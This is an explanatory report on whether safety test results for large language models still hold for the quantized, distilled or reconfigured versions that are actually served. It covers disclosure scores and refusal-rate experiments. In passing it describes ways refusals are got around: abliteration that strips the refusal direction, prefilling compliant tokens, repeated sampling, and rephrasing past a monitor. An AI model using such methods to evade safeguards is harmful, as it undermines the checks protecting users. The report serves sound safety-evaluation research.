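# Whether safety evaluations of full models hold for the quantized and distilled versions that are served

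## What changes between the tested model and the served one?

Before releasing a large language model, its developer normally runs safety evaluations. Testers send the model harmful requests and count how many it declines, or they measure how much it could help with a dangerous task. The developer reports the results in a system card or model card, and customers, researchers and regulators treat them as facts about the product. But the product often differs from the model that was tested. To save memory and money, the company that runs the model may store its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, with fewer bits, which is called quantization. It may also offer a smaller model trained to imitate the larger one, which is called distillation. Experiments are needed to find out whether the safety results still hold after such a change, and most of the controlled ones so far concern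 open models of about 1 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

The *tested version* of a model is the exact combination of weights, precision and settings on which someone ran a safety evaluation, and the *served version* is the exact combination that answers users' requests. The two can be the same, and one product name can cover several of each. The company serving a model may not be its developer. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and independent hosts run these open-weight models on their own servers and sell access to each one at an address called an endpoint.

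### Weights, precision and rounding

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Large models have billions of them, and "70B" in a model's name means it has about 70 billion. Precision is the number of bits used to store each weight. Developers have usually trained and released models at 16 bits, most often in the BF16 format. The 8-bit formats include FP8 and INT8, and the 4-bit formats include INT4, FP4, MXFP4 and NVFP4. Going from 16 bits to 4 reduces the number of distinct values the bits can represent from 65,536 to 16.

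To store weights in four bits each, software divides them into small groups, picks one step size for each group, and rounds each weight to a whole number of steps. *A 35B Hybrid-Attention Mixture-of-Experts Model on a 6GB 2011 GPU* (2026) describes a typical format, with whole numbers from -7 to 7, one step size per group, and two weights packed into each byte. For example, if a group contains the weights 0.62, -0.11, 0.04 and 0.70, a step of 0.1 makes the largest exactly 7 steps, and the others round to 6, -1 and 0. Multiplying by the step then gives 0.6, -0.1, 0 and 0.7. The first weight is off by 0.02, the second is off by 0.01, and the third has been rounded to zero.

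A layer of the network multiplies its weights by incoming signals and adds up the products. With signals of 1, 2, 3 and 1, the original four weights give 1.22 and the rounded ones give 1.10. A model performs billions of these multiplications for each token, and many of the errors cancel. The remaining errors slightly change the probability of every possible next token. The most likely token usually stays the same, but if the top two were nearly equally likely, their order can swap, and everything the model writes afterwards then follows from a different word.

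The rounding error depends on the largest weight in the group. If the fourth weight had been 7.0 instead of 0.70, the step would have been 1, and the first three weights would have been rounded to 1, 0 and 0. Much of the work in quantization is handling such outliers. The error also depends on the number format. INT formats space their values evenly, as in the example. FP formats use some of their bits for an exponent, which places the values closer together near zero. A 4-bit float, for example, can represent the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, multiplied by the scale. MXFP4 and NVFP4 both use 4-bit floats but have different rules for the scale shared by each block of weights.

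Providers accept these changes to save memory. Seventy billion weights take 140 GB at 16 bits each, 70 GB at 8 bits and 35 GB at 4 bits. At 35 GB they fit on one data-centre GPU, the kind of processor that runs these models. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) points out that a model on a single GPU no longer has to pass data between chips, which can speed it up more than the quantization itself does. Real files are a little larger than this arithmetic predicts, partly because the scales also need storage. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives 64 GB for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 in BF16 and 19.2 GB for its 4-bit version, which is 30% of the BF16 size rather than 25%.

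### Which numbers get rounded

Weight-only quantization rounds the weights but leaves the activations, the intermediate numbers each layer passes to the next, at 16 bits. Quantizing the activations too lets the chip multiply in 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic, which is faster. But activations change with every prompt, so nobody can inspect them all beforehand the way they can inspect the weights.

Engineers also quantize the key-value cache, which stores the results of a model's computations on the conversation so far so that the model need not repeat them for each new token. The cache grows with the length of the conversation and the number of users. *Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization* (2026) found that on one 27-billion-parameter model, an 8-bit cache changed no task score by more than the variation between repeated runs, and let the server hold 1.8 to 1.9 times as much context.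 At 4 bits, the results depend on the method. *SAW-INT4* (2026) tested Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters and GLM-4.7, and some scored zero with plain rounding of the cache. A rotation that spreads outliers over many entries before rounding brought such models back to within 1 to 3 points of their 16-bit scores.

*Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models under Microscaling Floating Point Formats* (2026) sets out the shorthand researchers use for these choices. W4A8 means 4-bit weights with 8-bit activations, and a KV figure after it gives the precision of the cache. A label such as "4-bit" leaves most of this unspecified, so two hosts can both use it accurately and still run different arithmetic at every layer.

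### Quantization after training and during it

Post-training quantization rounds the weights of a finished model without another full training run. It takes hours rather than weeks, and anyone who holds the weights can do it, including a host or hobbyist who had no part in the safety tests. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) describes three families of these methods as the mainstream for models that people run on their own machines.

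- AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) runs sample text through the model to find which weights meet the largest activations. It scales those weights up before the rounding, and compensates elsewhere, so that they lose less accuracy than the rest.
- GPTQ rounds the weights of a layer a few at a time. After each step it adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded, so that the layer's output on sample text stays as close as possible to the original.
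- GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers. One model commonly appears in it at a whole ladder of precisions, from about 2 bits per weight to 8, and users choose the rung that their memory allows.

AWQ and GPTQ both depend on the sample text, called calibration data. For the 4-bit AWQ version in *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers used 128 long transcripts of a model carrying out multi-step tasks as an agent. Another team could use encyclopedia articles and get different 4-bit weights from the same original model.

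In quantization-aware training, the model computes its outputs with rounded weights, so its errors include those caused by rounding. When training then calculates how to change each weight, it ignores the rounding, because a tiny change to a weight almost never changes its rounded value and the calculated adjustment would almost always be zero. It applies the changes to a high-precision copy of the weights. Over many steps, the weights settle at values that still work after rounding.

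Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* that most research looked at post-training quantization because quantization-aware training was computationally infeasible for large models. Developers have since used quantization-aware training at scale. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, describes a 4-bit version in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). During reinforcement learning, when a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, DeepSeek generated the practice answers with the real 4-bit weights so that the model's behaviour in training would match its behaviour "with online deployment".

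OpenAI post-trained its two open-weight models with most of their weights already in MXFP4, a 4-bit format, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The larger model has 116.8 billion parameters and would need about 234 GB at 16 bits, but OpenAI's file takes 60.8 GiB (about 65 GB). The 4-bit version of such a model is the one the developer trained and released, so a safety test of that version is a test of the original, not of a degraded copy. Doubts about whether safety results carry over apply mainly to versions that other people make afterwards.

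### Distillation

A quantized model is the same network with coarser numbers. A distilled model is a different network. The student, usually smaller, trains to reproduce the outputs of a teacher. In the fullest form of the method, both models read the same text, and at each position each of them assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. Training then reduces the divergence between the two sets of probabilities. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) uses the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which at one position is

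KL(S ∥ T) = Σ S(v) · log [ S(v) / T(v) ]

where S(v) is the student's probability for token v, T(v) is the teacher's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is zero when the two agree exactly. Suppose that only two tokens are in play, and that the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1 where the student gives 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31, and the next training step pushes the student's 0.6 upwards. The full loss adds up this quantity over every position in an answer that the student itself wrote. A vocabulary can run to 262,000 tokens, as Gemma 4's does, so many developers compare only the handful that the student rates highest. DeepSeek-V4 is an exception: *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that its developers computed the divergence over the full vocabulary.

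In a simpler and very common form of distillation, the teacher generates answers to a large set of prompts, and the developer fine-tunes the student on them, which means continuing its training on those examples alone. This method doesn't need the teacher's probabilities, so it also works with closed models whose providers sell only the answers. But the student sees only one answer per prompt instead of the full distribution, and it learns nothing directly about prompts the developer left out. If the prompts are mathematics and programming problems, for example, the answers will contain few refusals for the student to copy.

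Developers also combine quantization and distillation. In *OnlineQAT* (2026), a student model at very low precision trains to match its teacher by the same reverse divergence. For the NVFP4 version of Laguna, plain post-training quantization lowered quality too much, so the developers used distillation to recover it. Any tests of the 16-bit original were done before this additional training changed the weights.

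### Which precisions are in use

The precision of served open-weight models is only partly documented. OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, the manual of a marketplace that forwards requests to many hosts, lists eleven precision labels that a host may declare, from 4-bit integers to 32-bit floats, plus "unknown". *Forty Questions* (2026), an audit of 96 endpoints on the marketplace for 13 open-weight models, lists what each host declared in October 2026: FP8 at 39 endpoints, a 4-bit format at 14, a 16-bit format at 12, and nothing at 31. Of the 65 endpoints with a declared precision, 53 were listed at 8 bits or fewer, although the manual says that most language models still use 16-bit formats in training and serving. The audit did not check these declarations by measuring precision. The models include Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 235B, all far larger than those in most safety experiments.

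Hosts have some reason to think FP8 is harmless. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* summarises over 500,000 evaluations of Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. In these evaluations, any loss of accuracy from FP8 was smaller than the measurement noise, and 4-bit weights often performed about as well as 8-bit ones. The evaluations covered academic benchmarks and practical tasks but did not test refusals.

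Current large releases that go below 8 bits mix precisions inside one model. Many are mixtures of experts, in which each layer holds many sub-networks (the experts) and a router picks a few for each token. The experts hold most of the weights, so they go to 4 bits first. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) compares three such releases. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has its experts in MXFP4 and leaves the attention layers, router, embeddings and output layer unconverted. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking has most of its experts in INT4 and those same other parts in BF16. DeepSeek's 4-bit release has most of its experts in FP4 and most other parameters in FP8. With smaller models, more of the choice falls to the host. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026) surveys seven recipes, from FP8 to MXFP4, that a team might choose when it serves a model of 9 to 20 billion parameters itself.

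Testers, too, may not know the precision of the models they test. *Think Fast* (2026), which measured how long a task models can complete without written-out reasoning, accessed many open models through OpenRouter, and hosts of several of them had declared no precision. The researchers used these endpoints anyway, assuming that a host running a model below FP8 would disclose it. Nothing forces hosts to do so, so the precision at which those models were tested is a guess.

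There is less evidence about the precision of closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. OpenRouter's precision labels concern open-weight models. The method in *Forty Questions* can identify a closed model from its answers and detect text that someone added to the prompt, but it does not reveal how many bits the weights have. It is therefore a presumption that companies serve closed models at 8 or 4 bits, though a reasonable one, since they pay for the same kinds of chips and memory as hosts of open-weight models. *RTP-LLM* (2026) offers some indirect support, because it describes weight-only quantization and 8-bit or 4-bit caches as techniques in use in the engine with which Alibaba serves models. However, it does not give the settings for any particular product, and outsiders cannot infer from a company's incentive to quantize whether it tested a model before or after doing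 so.

### Differences outside precision and distillation

Training produces a series of saved copies of the model, called checkpoints. Because testing takes time, a developer may run its longest evaluations on an earlier checkpoint and release a later one. The weights of the two then differ, even if their numerical precision is the same.

Other changes leave the weights alone. A system prompt is text that the developer or host places before the user's message, often without the user seeing it, and changing it can change how a model answers the same question. *Forty Questions* reports that a one-line question sent through the OpenRouter marketplace was billed as 1,247 input tokens for Grok 4.7 and 12 for GPT-4o. Either the developer or the marketplace had added over a thousand tokens of hidden text before the question to Grok. A host can also switch off reasoning, the intermediate steps that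 many models can write out before they answer. Of 15 endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Flash in the same audit, 11 reasoned on nearly every call and three on none.

Safety classifiers are separate models that screen requests and answers and block some of them. A developer may test a model with the classifiers switched off, to see what it would do alone, and then serve it with them switched on. The served version of a closed model can therefore be safer than the tested one, so differences between the two don't always reduce safety. Someone who downloads open weights gets no classifiers unless they add them.

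Sampling settings govern how the software picks a token from the model's probabilities. At temperature 0 it always takes the most likely token, while at higher temperatures it draws at random according to the probabilities. Suppose a model at its ordinary temperature setting would refuse a certain request in 98 of 100 random draws. A test at temperature 0 would most likely record only a refusal, but a user who sends the request 50 times at the ordinary setting has about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

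Batching can also change a model's output, though more subtly. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because the chip rounds after each addition, the order slightly alters the sum, and this can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. *Forty Questions* cites a study of shared endpoints in which exact repeats of a request on the next day agreed at a rate of only 0.78. A tested and a served version would therefore disagree somewhat even if nobody had deliberately changed anything. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026), which compared hosts of the same open models, does not attribute the differences it measured to a particular cause, because quantization, batching, sampling settings, software bugs and the marketplace itself could each produce them.

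### Capability and behaviour

Safety evaluations measure both capabilities and behaviour, and quantizing or distilling a model can affect the two differently. Capability evaluations test what a model can do, including dangerous tasks, when testers elicit its best performance. Behavioural safety evaluations test whether it tends to refuse harmful requests, resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its refusals) or tell the truth. The most common behavioural measure is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that the model declines.

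An experiment by Kharinaev and colleagues shows that a model's answers can become much less safe while its score on a test of safety knowledge stays the same. They compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with an "abliterated" copy, from which someone had removed the internal direction that produces refusals. Neither model was quantized; both ran at 16 bits. The two had the same average score, 73.9%, on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of knowledge of safety concepts. But when five linguists read the models' free-form answers to risky questions, they judged 90.6% of the original's answers safe and 58.7% of the copy's. Kadadekar accordingly separates general tests such as MMLU, which covers school and university subjects, from direct tests of refusal and truthfulness.

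Quantization usually makes a model slightly less capable or leaves its capabilities unchanged. A capability test on the 16-bit version therefore tends to overstate what the 4-bit version can do, which errs on the side of caution for dangerous skills. However, the served version may be more capable than the tested one if its settings give it more room to reason. Behaviour, unlike capability, has no usual direction of change, and a quantized or distilled model may refuse requests more or less often than the original.

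The tested and served versions can have the same refusal rate but refuse different requests. A flip is a prompt on which two versions give different verdicts, such as a refusal from one and compliance from the other. Suppose each version refuses 90 of the same 100 harmful requests, with no overlap between the ten that each one answers. Their refusal rates are equal, but there are 20 flips, and ten of those are requests that the tested version declined and the served version answers.

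## Which version do developers test, and what do they disclose?

Customers can tell whether a published safety result describes the model they are using only if they know which version the developer tested and which version it serves them. OpenAI and Anthropic published many test results for their flagship models of 2025 but did not disclose the precision at which they served the models. Anyone can read the precision of an open-weight model from its published files, but some developers of these models released no safety results with them.

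### A transparency score for quantization

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose, using 100 indicators worth one point each. The scores are for each company's flagship model as of about May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4, Google's Gemini 2.5, Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek-R1. These companies have all released newer models since, so the scores describe past practice.

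A company earns the point for the index's quantization indicator if it discloses the model's precision in each of its five largest distribution channels, meaning the services people use to query the model or download its weights. The index gives an example of a qualifying answer: "We serve the model at 16-bit precision on all distribution channels."

OpenAI received no point for o3. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which hosts the index, lists the company's answer as "Not disclosed". Anthropic also received no point for Claude 4. According to CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the company called the information proprietary and said it was protecting its competitive advantages and intellectual property.

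These zeros don't show that either company quantizes its models, because a company that serves its model at 16 bits without saying so also scores zero. A point wouldn't show that the tested and served versions match, either. The sample answer earns the point without stating the precision at which the developer ran its safety tests, and none of the index's 30 indicators about the model itself covers that precision.

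Two other indicators concern whether outsiders could repeat the developer's capability and risk evaluations. To earn them, a company must release its evaluation code and prompts, and OpenAI earned neither for o3. But even with the code, outsiders can only run a closed model through the company's service, so they would be testing the served version. If their score differed from the one in the system card, they could not tell whether the cause was the precision, a later checkpoint or a different system prompt.

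Anthropic's reason for secrecy is plausible when applied to the number of bits. Precision affects how much memory a model needs and how many users one chip can serve, so a competitor who knew it could better estimate Anthropic's costs. But a developer could state that it tested safety at the same precision it serves, without naming that precision. This would tell customers what they need to know about safety and give competitors very little. It would not earn the point, however, because the indicator requires developers to disclose the precision itself.

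The indicator covers each channel separately because one model can run on several companies' hardware. Anthropic told the index that Claude 4 had four channels: Claude.ai, Anthropic's own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic promises in its documentation that models with the same snapshot date are "identical across all platforms". If "identical" includes precision, a safety test on one channel would apply to the others, apart from any differences in prompts and filters. If it means only that each platform's copy is made from the same trained model, the platforms could still run it at different precisions. OpenAI did not disclose its five largest channels for o3, so outsiders have no list of the places where its precision might vary.

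Another indicator covers distillation. A company earns the point if it names any models from which its own model derives and the method it used, or if it states that there are none. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI (for o3) and xAI scored zero on all four indicators in the group that includes this one. Anthropic earned the point by answering that it develops its Claude models independently and does not derive them from "other frontier models". This rules out a competitor's model as the teacher, but it is less clear whether it rules out distilling a larger Claude model into a smaller one. The graders read the answer as saying that Claude derives from no model at all.

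The average score on the whole index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, and Stanford (2025) made this decline in transparency the main finding of its announcement. However, the two editions used largely different questions. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged, and Wan and colleagues deliberately made several stricter. Companies also cooperated less, with 30% of those contacted agreeing to submit reports about themselves, down from 74% in 2024. Stanford CRFM (2025) lists six companies for which the index team had to prepare the reports, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.

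The index also scored only developers, not independent hosts, and Moonshot AI was not among the 13 companies. According to the scoring notes, distribution channels can arise without the developer's knowledge, so the developer of an open-weight model can disclose the precision of the files it published but may not know the precision at which a host runs them.

### Tests on successive checkpoints

The index's company reports also quote developers' descriptions of their tests. The table compares four developers. Its entries for the two open-weight models draw on Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* and *DeepSeek Transparency Report*.

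| Model | Versions used in safety tests | Risk results at release | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Intermediate checkpoints and launch candidates | Published | Not disclosed |
| Anthropic Claude 4 | Successive snapshots, the last in "roughly their final forms" | Published | Withheld as proprietary |
| Meta Llama 4 | Evaluations "throughout training" | Conclusions only | Readable from the published weights |
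| DeepSeek-R1 | No risk evaluations disclosed | None | Readable from the published weights |

OpenAI's account of o3 is the most specific. The company ran automated evaluations throughout training and on intermediate checkpoints of o3 and the smaller o4-mini, followed by "a final automated eval sweep on the launch candidates". A launch candidate is a version that the developer intends to release unless it finds a problem, so at least some of the results come from a version very close to the released model. But the sweep covered only tests that software can run by itself. Expert red-teaming, in which people spend days or weeks looking for ways to make a model misbehave, is much harder to repeat in the last days before a launch.

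OpenAI also gave outside testers both early checkpoints and final launch candidates of o3. The testers included METR, a nonprofit that evaluates dangerous capabilities, and the American and British government institutes for AI safety and security. OpenAI provided early access to a preliminary version of its safeguards as well. Its statement lists what the testers received but does not match each of their findings to a version. A finding from an early checkpoint may therefore describe a model that the public never used.

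Anthropic wrote in the Claude 4 system card that it tested Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 "in roughly their final forms" at an internal event before launch. Its testers had found faults in earlier snapshots. One snapshot responded to some requests before it had the full context of the user's intent, and Anthropic's fine-tuning team improved this in later ones. While investigating another fault, the company found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset containing harmful system prompts. Correcting that fault took several changes to the training.

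These cases show why the tested version often differs from the released one. Developers test models partly to find faults, and fixing a fault usually means training the model further, which changes the weights. The original test results then apply to an earlier version of the model. Unlike the rounding errors of quantization, this extra training is intended to change the model's behaviour. It probably makes the model safer on the fault that the developer set out to fix, but it can also affect how the model handles other requests, and developers can find out whether it did only by repeating the tests.

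Even repeating an evaluation on the served version can miss small differences. With its safeguards on, Claude Opus 4 gave harmless responses to 98.76% of requests that violated Anthropic's usage policy, with a margin of error of 0.27 percentage points. If a slightly different served version gave a harmful response to one more request in every 500, its harmless rate would be 0.2 points lower. That is within the margin, so the developer would report the two versions as equally safe. Over a million such requests, that would mean 2,000 more harmful responses. Counting the responses that flip between harmless and harmful would detect more of these changes than comparing averages.

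### Versions that only testers use

Some tests use versions that the developer never intends to release. Developers train a "helpful-only" model to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Testers use it to measure dangerous capabilities, because they learn little about a model's knowledge of pathogens if it refuses every question about them. Someone who jailbreaks the released model might get the same knowledge, so the helpful-only result serves as an estimate of the worst case.

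OpenAI compared the helpful-only version of o3 with the launch candidates on long questions about biological threats, and reported that the launch candidates "consistently refuse all operational planning steps". It also plotted cybersecurity results with and without refusals. Readers need the helpful-only results to judge the model's capabilities and the launch candidates' results to judge its behaviour. The launch candidates may refuse to share dangerous knowledge that the model has, so a high helpful-only score does not mean that ordinary users can get dangerous help.

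The distinction between the tested and served versions is easy to lose when results are reported outside the system card. In its report to the transparency index, OpenAI gave 71% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software engineering tasks, as a headline result for o3. In the system card, it attributed that score to the helpful-only model, which it did not sell. The two versions may score similarly, since repairing software rarely calls for a refusal.

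Safeguards outside the model create a similar difference. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with classifiers that block a narrow range of dangerous content in real time. It first tested the model without them, then reran the biology-related prompts with them, and the classifiers blocked every harmful response. It also published results with and without safeguards for prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in a web page or document to take control of the model. For Claude Opus 4, the results with safeguards are closer to what users of Anthropic's own service experience, and the results without them show how much depends on the safeguards working.

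OpenAI evaluated its monitor for biological risks by simulating the monitor's blocking rules on a set of red-teaming prompts. The rules missed four, for a recall (the share of harmful cases caught) of 98.7%, which implies a set of roughly 300 cases. Because the prompts were fixed, the simulation doesn't measure how well the rules work against users who rephrase a blocked request until it gets through.

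The prompt can differ as well. Anthropic's announcement of Claude 4 included Tau-bench, a benchmark in which a model acts as a customer service agent for an airline or a retailer. Anthropic added text to the instructions for both roles, telling Claude to make better use of its reasoning abilities. A business that builds a similar agent may not include such text in its own instructions, so it could get weaker results from the same weights. Anthropic disclosed the addition but not the full code and prompts, so it received no point for reproducibility. Tau-bench measures capability, but the same problem arises when a developer measures refusals under one system prompt and its customers use another.

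### Open weights and low-precision releases

The files of an open-weight model include much of the information that closed developers withhold. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*, which compares how models run on different hardware, lists the settings published with DeepSeek-R1. Many of the model's weights are in an FP8 format called E4M3, which uses one bit for the sign, four for the exponent and three for the fraction. Between 1 and 2, it can represent only values spaced 0.125 apart. Each block of 128 by 128 weights shares one scale. The software also converts activations to FP8 and computes their scales separately for each input. Other parts of the model are in BF16 or 32-bit floats.

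R1's original precision is FP8. *The DeepSeek Series*, a technical overview, notes that DeepSeek used FP8 mixed precision to train DeepSeek-V3, the 671-billion-parameter model on which R1 builds. This method does much of the arithmetic in 8 bits and the more sensitive steps at higher precision. A host that serves R1 in FP8 may therefore be running DeepSeek's own file, but one that serves it at 4 bits must be using a version that it or someone else quantized further.

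gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking, which OpenAI and Moonshot released with most of their weights at 4 bits, allow the same match at a lower precision. Disclosure depends on the form of release. For example, OpenAI published the exact 4-bit format of gpt-oss, which anyone who downloaded the weights could have found anyway, but did not disclose the precision of o3, which outsiders cannot inspect.

When a developer releases a model at low precision, the tested and served versions can be the same, but only if the developer ran its safety tests on the released file, not on an earlier checkpoint or a 16-bit copy, and the host leaves the file and its settings unchanged. A host whose chips lack FP8 arithmetic, for example, might convert R1 to BF16. The weights would hardly change, but the activations would no longer be rounded to 8 bits, so some outputs would differ. Hosts also can't determine every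 setting from the published documents. DeepSeek's model card lists a context window of 128K tokens for R1, while the configuration file for the model's May 2025 update allows 163,840.

Stanford's graders found no risk evaluations that DeepSeek had published with DeepSeek-R1, so even a host running the file exactly as released had no safety results from the developer to cite. DeepSeek published results for the smaller models it distilled from R1, but only on tests of mathematics, science and programming.

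Meta published few results from its safety work on Llama 4. It tested whether the models could help people make chemical or biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and concluded that they did not plausibly enable catastrophic cyber outcomes. The graders withheld the point for risk evaluations because Meta had not disclosed the results behind such conclusions. Readers therefore cannot tell how close the models came to a worrying score, or whether a small change in the served version could matter.

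Meta's model card, as reproduced on Microsoft Azure's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* page, has one sentence that bears directly on precision. It states that Meta carried out "fine-tuning, quantization, annotation, and evaluation" on its production infrastructure. Running evaluations on production systems should reduce the differences between the tested model and the one Meta serves, but the sentence does not specify whether Meta evaluated the model before or after quantizing it. The sentence also covers only Meta's infrastructure, so Azure customers cannot tell from it whether the version they use is the one Meta tested.

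Meta published much more about the safety of Muse Spark than it had about Llama 4, which it released in April 2025 without the risk results behind its conclusions. Williams (2026) reports that Meta released a 158-page safety report on Muse Spark about a week after launching the model in April 2026.

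## Does quantization change how a model behaves on safety tests?

Rounding a model to 8 bits usually moves its average refusal rate by a few percentage points at most. At 4 bits, the results range from no measurable change to a 68-point drop, depending on the model and the quantization method. These experiments used open models of 135 million to 8 billion parameters and mostly tested single answers to single requests, so they are weak evidence about much larger models or about agents that work over many steps.

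### Eight bits

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) compares full-precision Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with five quantized versions of each. Two of the quantization methods, FP8 and LLM.int8(), round both weights and activations to 8 bits and set the activation step sizes while the model runs. Two others, AWQ and GPTQ, round only the weights, to 4 bits.

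One of their benchmarks, MultiJail, has 315 harmful requests in each language. An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, labeled every answer safe, unsafe or invalid. The table gives the percentage of safe answers in English.

| Model | Full precision | FP8 | LLM.int8() | AWQ, 4-bit | GPTQ, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 92.9 | 92.4 | 93.1 | 93.7 | 93.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.3 | 82.3 | 83.1 | 80.6 | 78.7 |
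| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.1 | 86.7 | 88.1 | 87.7 | 87.0 |

Each figure is an average of three runs with different random seeds, and the standard deviation between runs was as high as 3.8 points. Most of these differences could therefore be due to chance.

A harsher test gave similar results at 8 bits. For each of the 300 harmful requests in HEx-PHI, the researchers generated answers under 49 different sampling settings and kept the most harmful one. The share of requests for which this worst answer was harmful (the attack success rate) changed by at most one percentage point, or three requests, under FP8 and LLM.int8(). The clearest exception was on Do-Not-Answer, a set of 939 requests, where Gemma's rate of harmful answers rose from 5.4% to 7.7% under both methods, or about 21 more harmful answers. The rates for Llama and Qwen changed by half a point or less on the same set.

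SmoothQuant, a third 8-bit method, failed completely on Gemma but caused no such failure in Llama or Qwen. The quantized Gemma gave invalid answers (nonsense or irrelevant text) to 99.8% of the English MultiJail requests, and on a general instruction-following test its win rate against an older model fell from 60% to 0.2%. Such answers can't help anyone do harm, but the automatic classifiers for Do-Not-Answer and HEx-PHI scored the model at 100% attack success, up from 5% and 9%. Gemini could label an answer invalid, whereas the HEx-PHI classifier could only label it harmful or not harmful. Someone who saw only the attack success rates would mistake this breakdown for a loss of refusals. Al Hakim and colleagues attribute the failure to spikes in the activations of Gemma's type of network, and they left this version out of their later comparisons.

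On average, 8-bit quantization also had little effect on the safety of much smaller models. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested eight models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters on the 520 harmful instructions of AdvBench, a widely used benchmark. It corrected the automated scores using human labels on a sample of answers. By this estimate, LLM.int8() raised the refusal rate from 63.6% to 64.8% and lowered the rate of harmful answers from 28.0% to 27.0%. SmolLM2-1.7B was the only individual model to change significantly, refusing about 10 percentage points more often.

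Average rates can hide many changed answers, though. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B on 562 harmful requests. Kaya started each reply with eight tokens of a compliant answer, a known way to get around refusals, and let the model continue. Rounding to 8 bits changed the rates of harmful answers by +0.7, -1.2 and -1.2 points, none of them significant. But the verdict on whether the answer was harmful flipped for 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of the requests, in both directions, so the changes almost cancelled out. Random sampling can't explain the flips, because Kaya always took the most likely token, and rerunning the 16-bit models reproduced their text exactly.

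With LLM.int8(), the same version of a model may refuse or answer a request depending on which other requests are in the batch. Abbas and colleagues sent SmolLM2-1.7B the AdvBench requests in batches of eight, then sent them again in shuffled order. At 16 bits, the refusal verdict changed for one of the 520 requests. At 8 bits it changed for 35, of which 15 were refused only in the original order and 20 only in the shuffled one. Batching causes tiny numerical differences, which can change how an activation is rounded to 8 bits, and the error then grows. The dependence on order disappeared when the researchers kept the activations at 16 bits. A shared server that uses LLM.int8() could refuse a request at one moment and answer it at another. The overall refusal rate was stable across the two orders, and in both it was 9 to 10 points higher at 8 bits than at 16.

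### Four bits

Abbas and colleagues found that the eight small models they tested became somewhat less safe when quantized to 4 bits with NF4, a weight-only format that needs no calibration data. They estimate that quantization lowered the refusal rate from 63.6% to 60.0% and raised the rate of harmful answers from 28.0% to 30.6%, a rise of 2.6 points (95% interval 1.7 to 3.5).

These averages combine models that hardly changed with models that changed a lot. According to the team's corrected keyword detector, four of the eight models refused significantly less often, and none refused significantly more often. The refusal rates of Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B changed by less than one percentage point, while SmolLM2-1.7B's fell by 18.5 points. SmolLM2-1.7B switched between refusing and not refusing on 28% of requests. It stopped refusing about 23% of all requests and started refusing about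 5%.

Kharinaev and colleagues found that the best 4-bit method depends on the model. They built OpenSafetyMini, a benchmark of 1,067 risky questions, by keeping questions that GPT-4o rated as likely to draw a refusal and removing poor ones by hand. The table shows the percentage of answers that an AI judge rated safe. QUIK rounds weights to evenly spaced values but leaves some of the most important ones unrounded. QUIP# and AQLM replace groups of weights with entries from a shared list of patterns.

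| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 93.1 | 84.8 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.5 | 83.1 |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.3 | 76.4 |
| QUIP#, 4-bit | 84.4 | 79.5 |
| AQLM, 2-bit | 89.0 | 77.9 |
| QUIP#, 2-bit | 84.3 | 70.1 |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. The linguists rated 90.8% of the QUIK version of Llama's answers safe, compared with 90.6% for the original, so their ratings agreed with the judge's in this case. The figures in the table come from an early version of the work with 24 settings. The audit later grew to 66 quantized variants, and according to Kaya, no method was consistently the safest.

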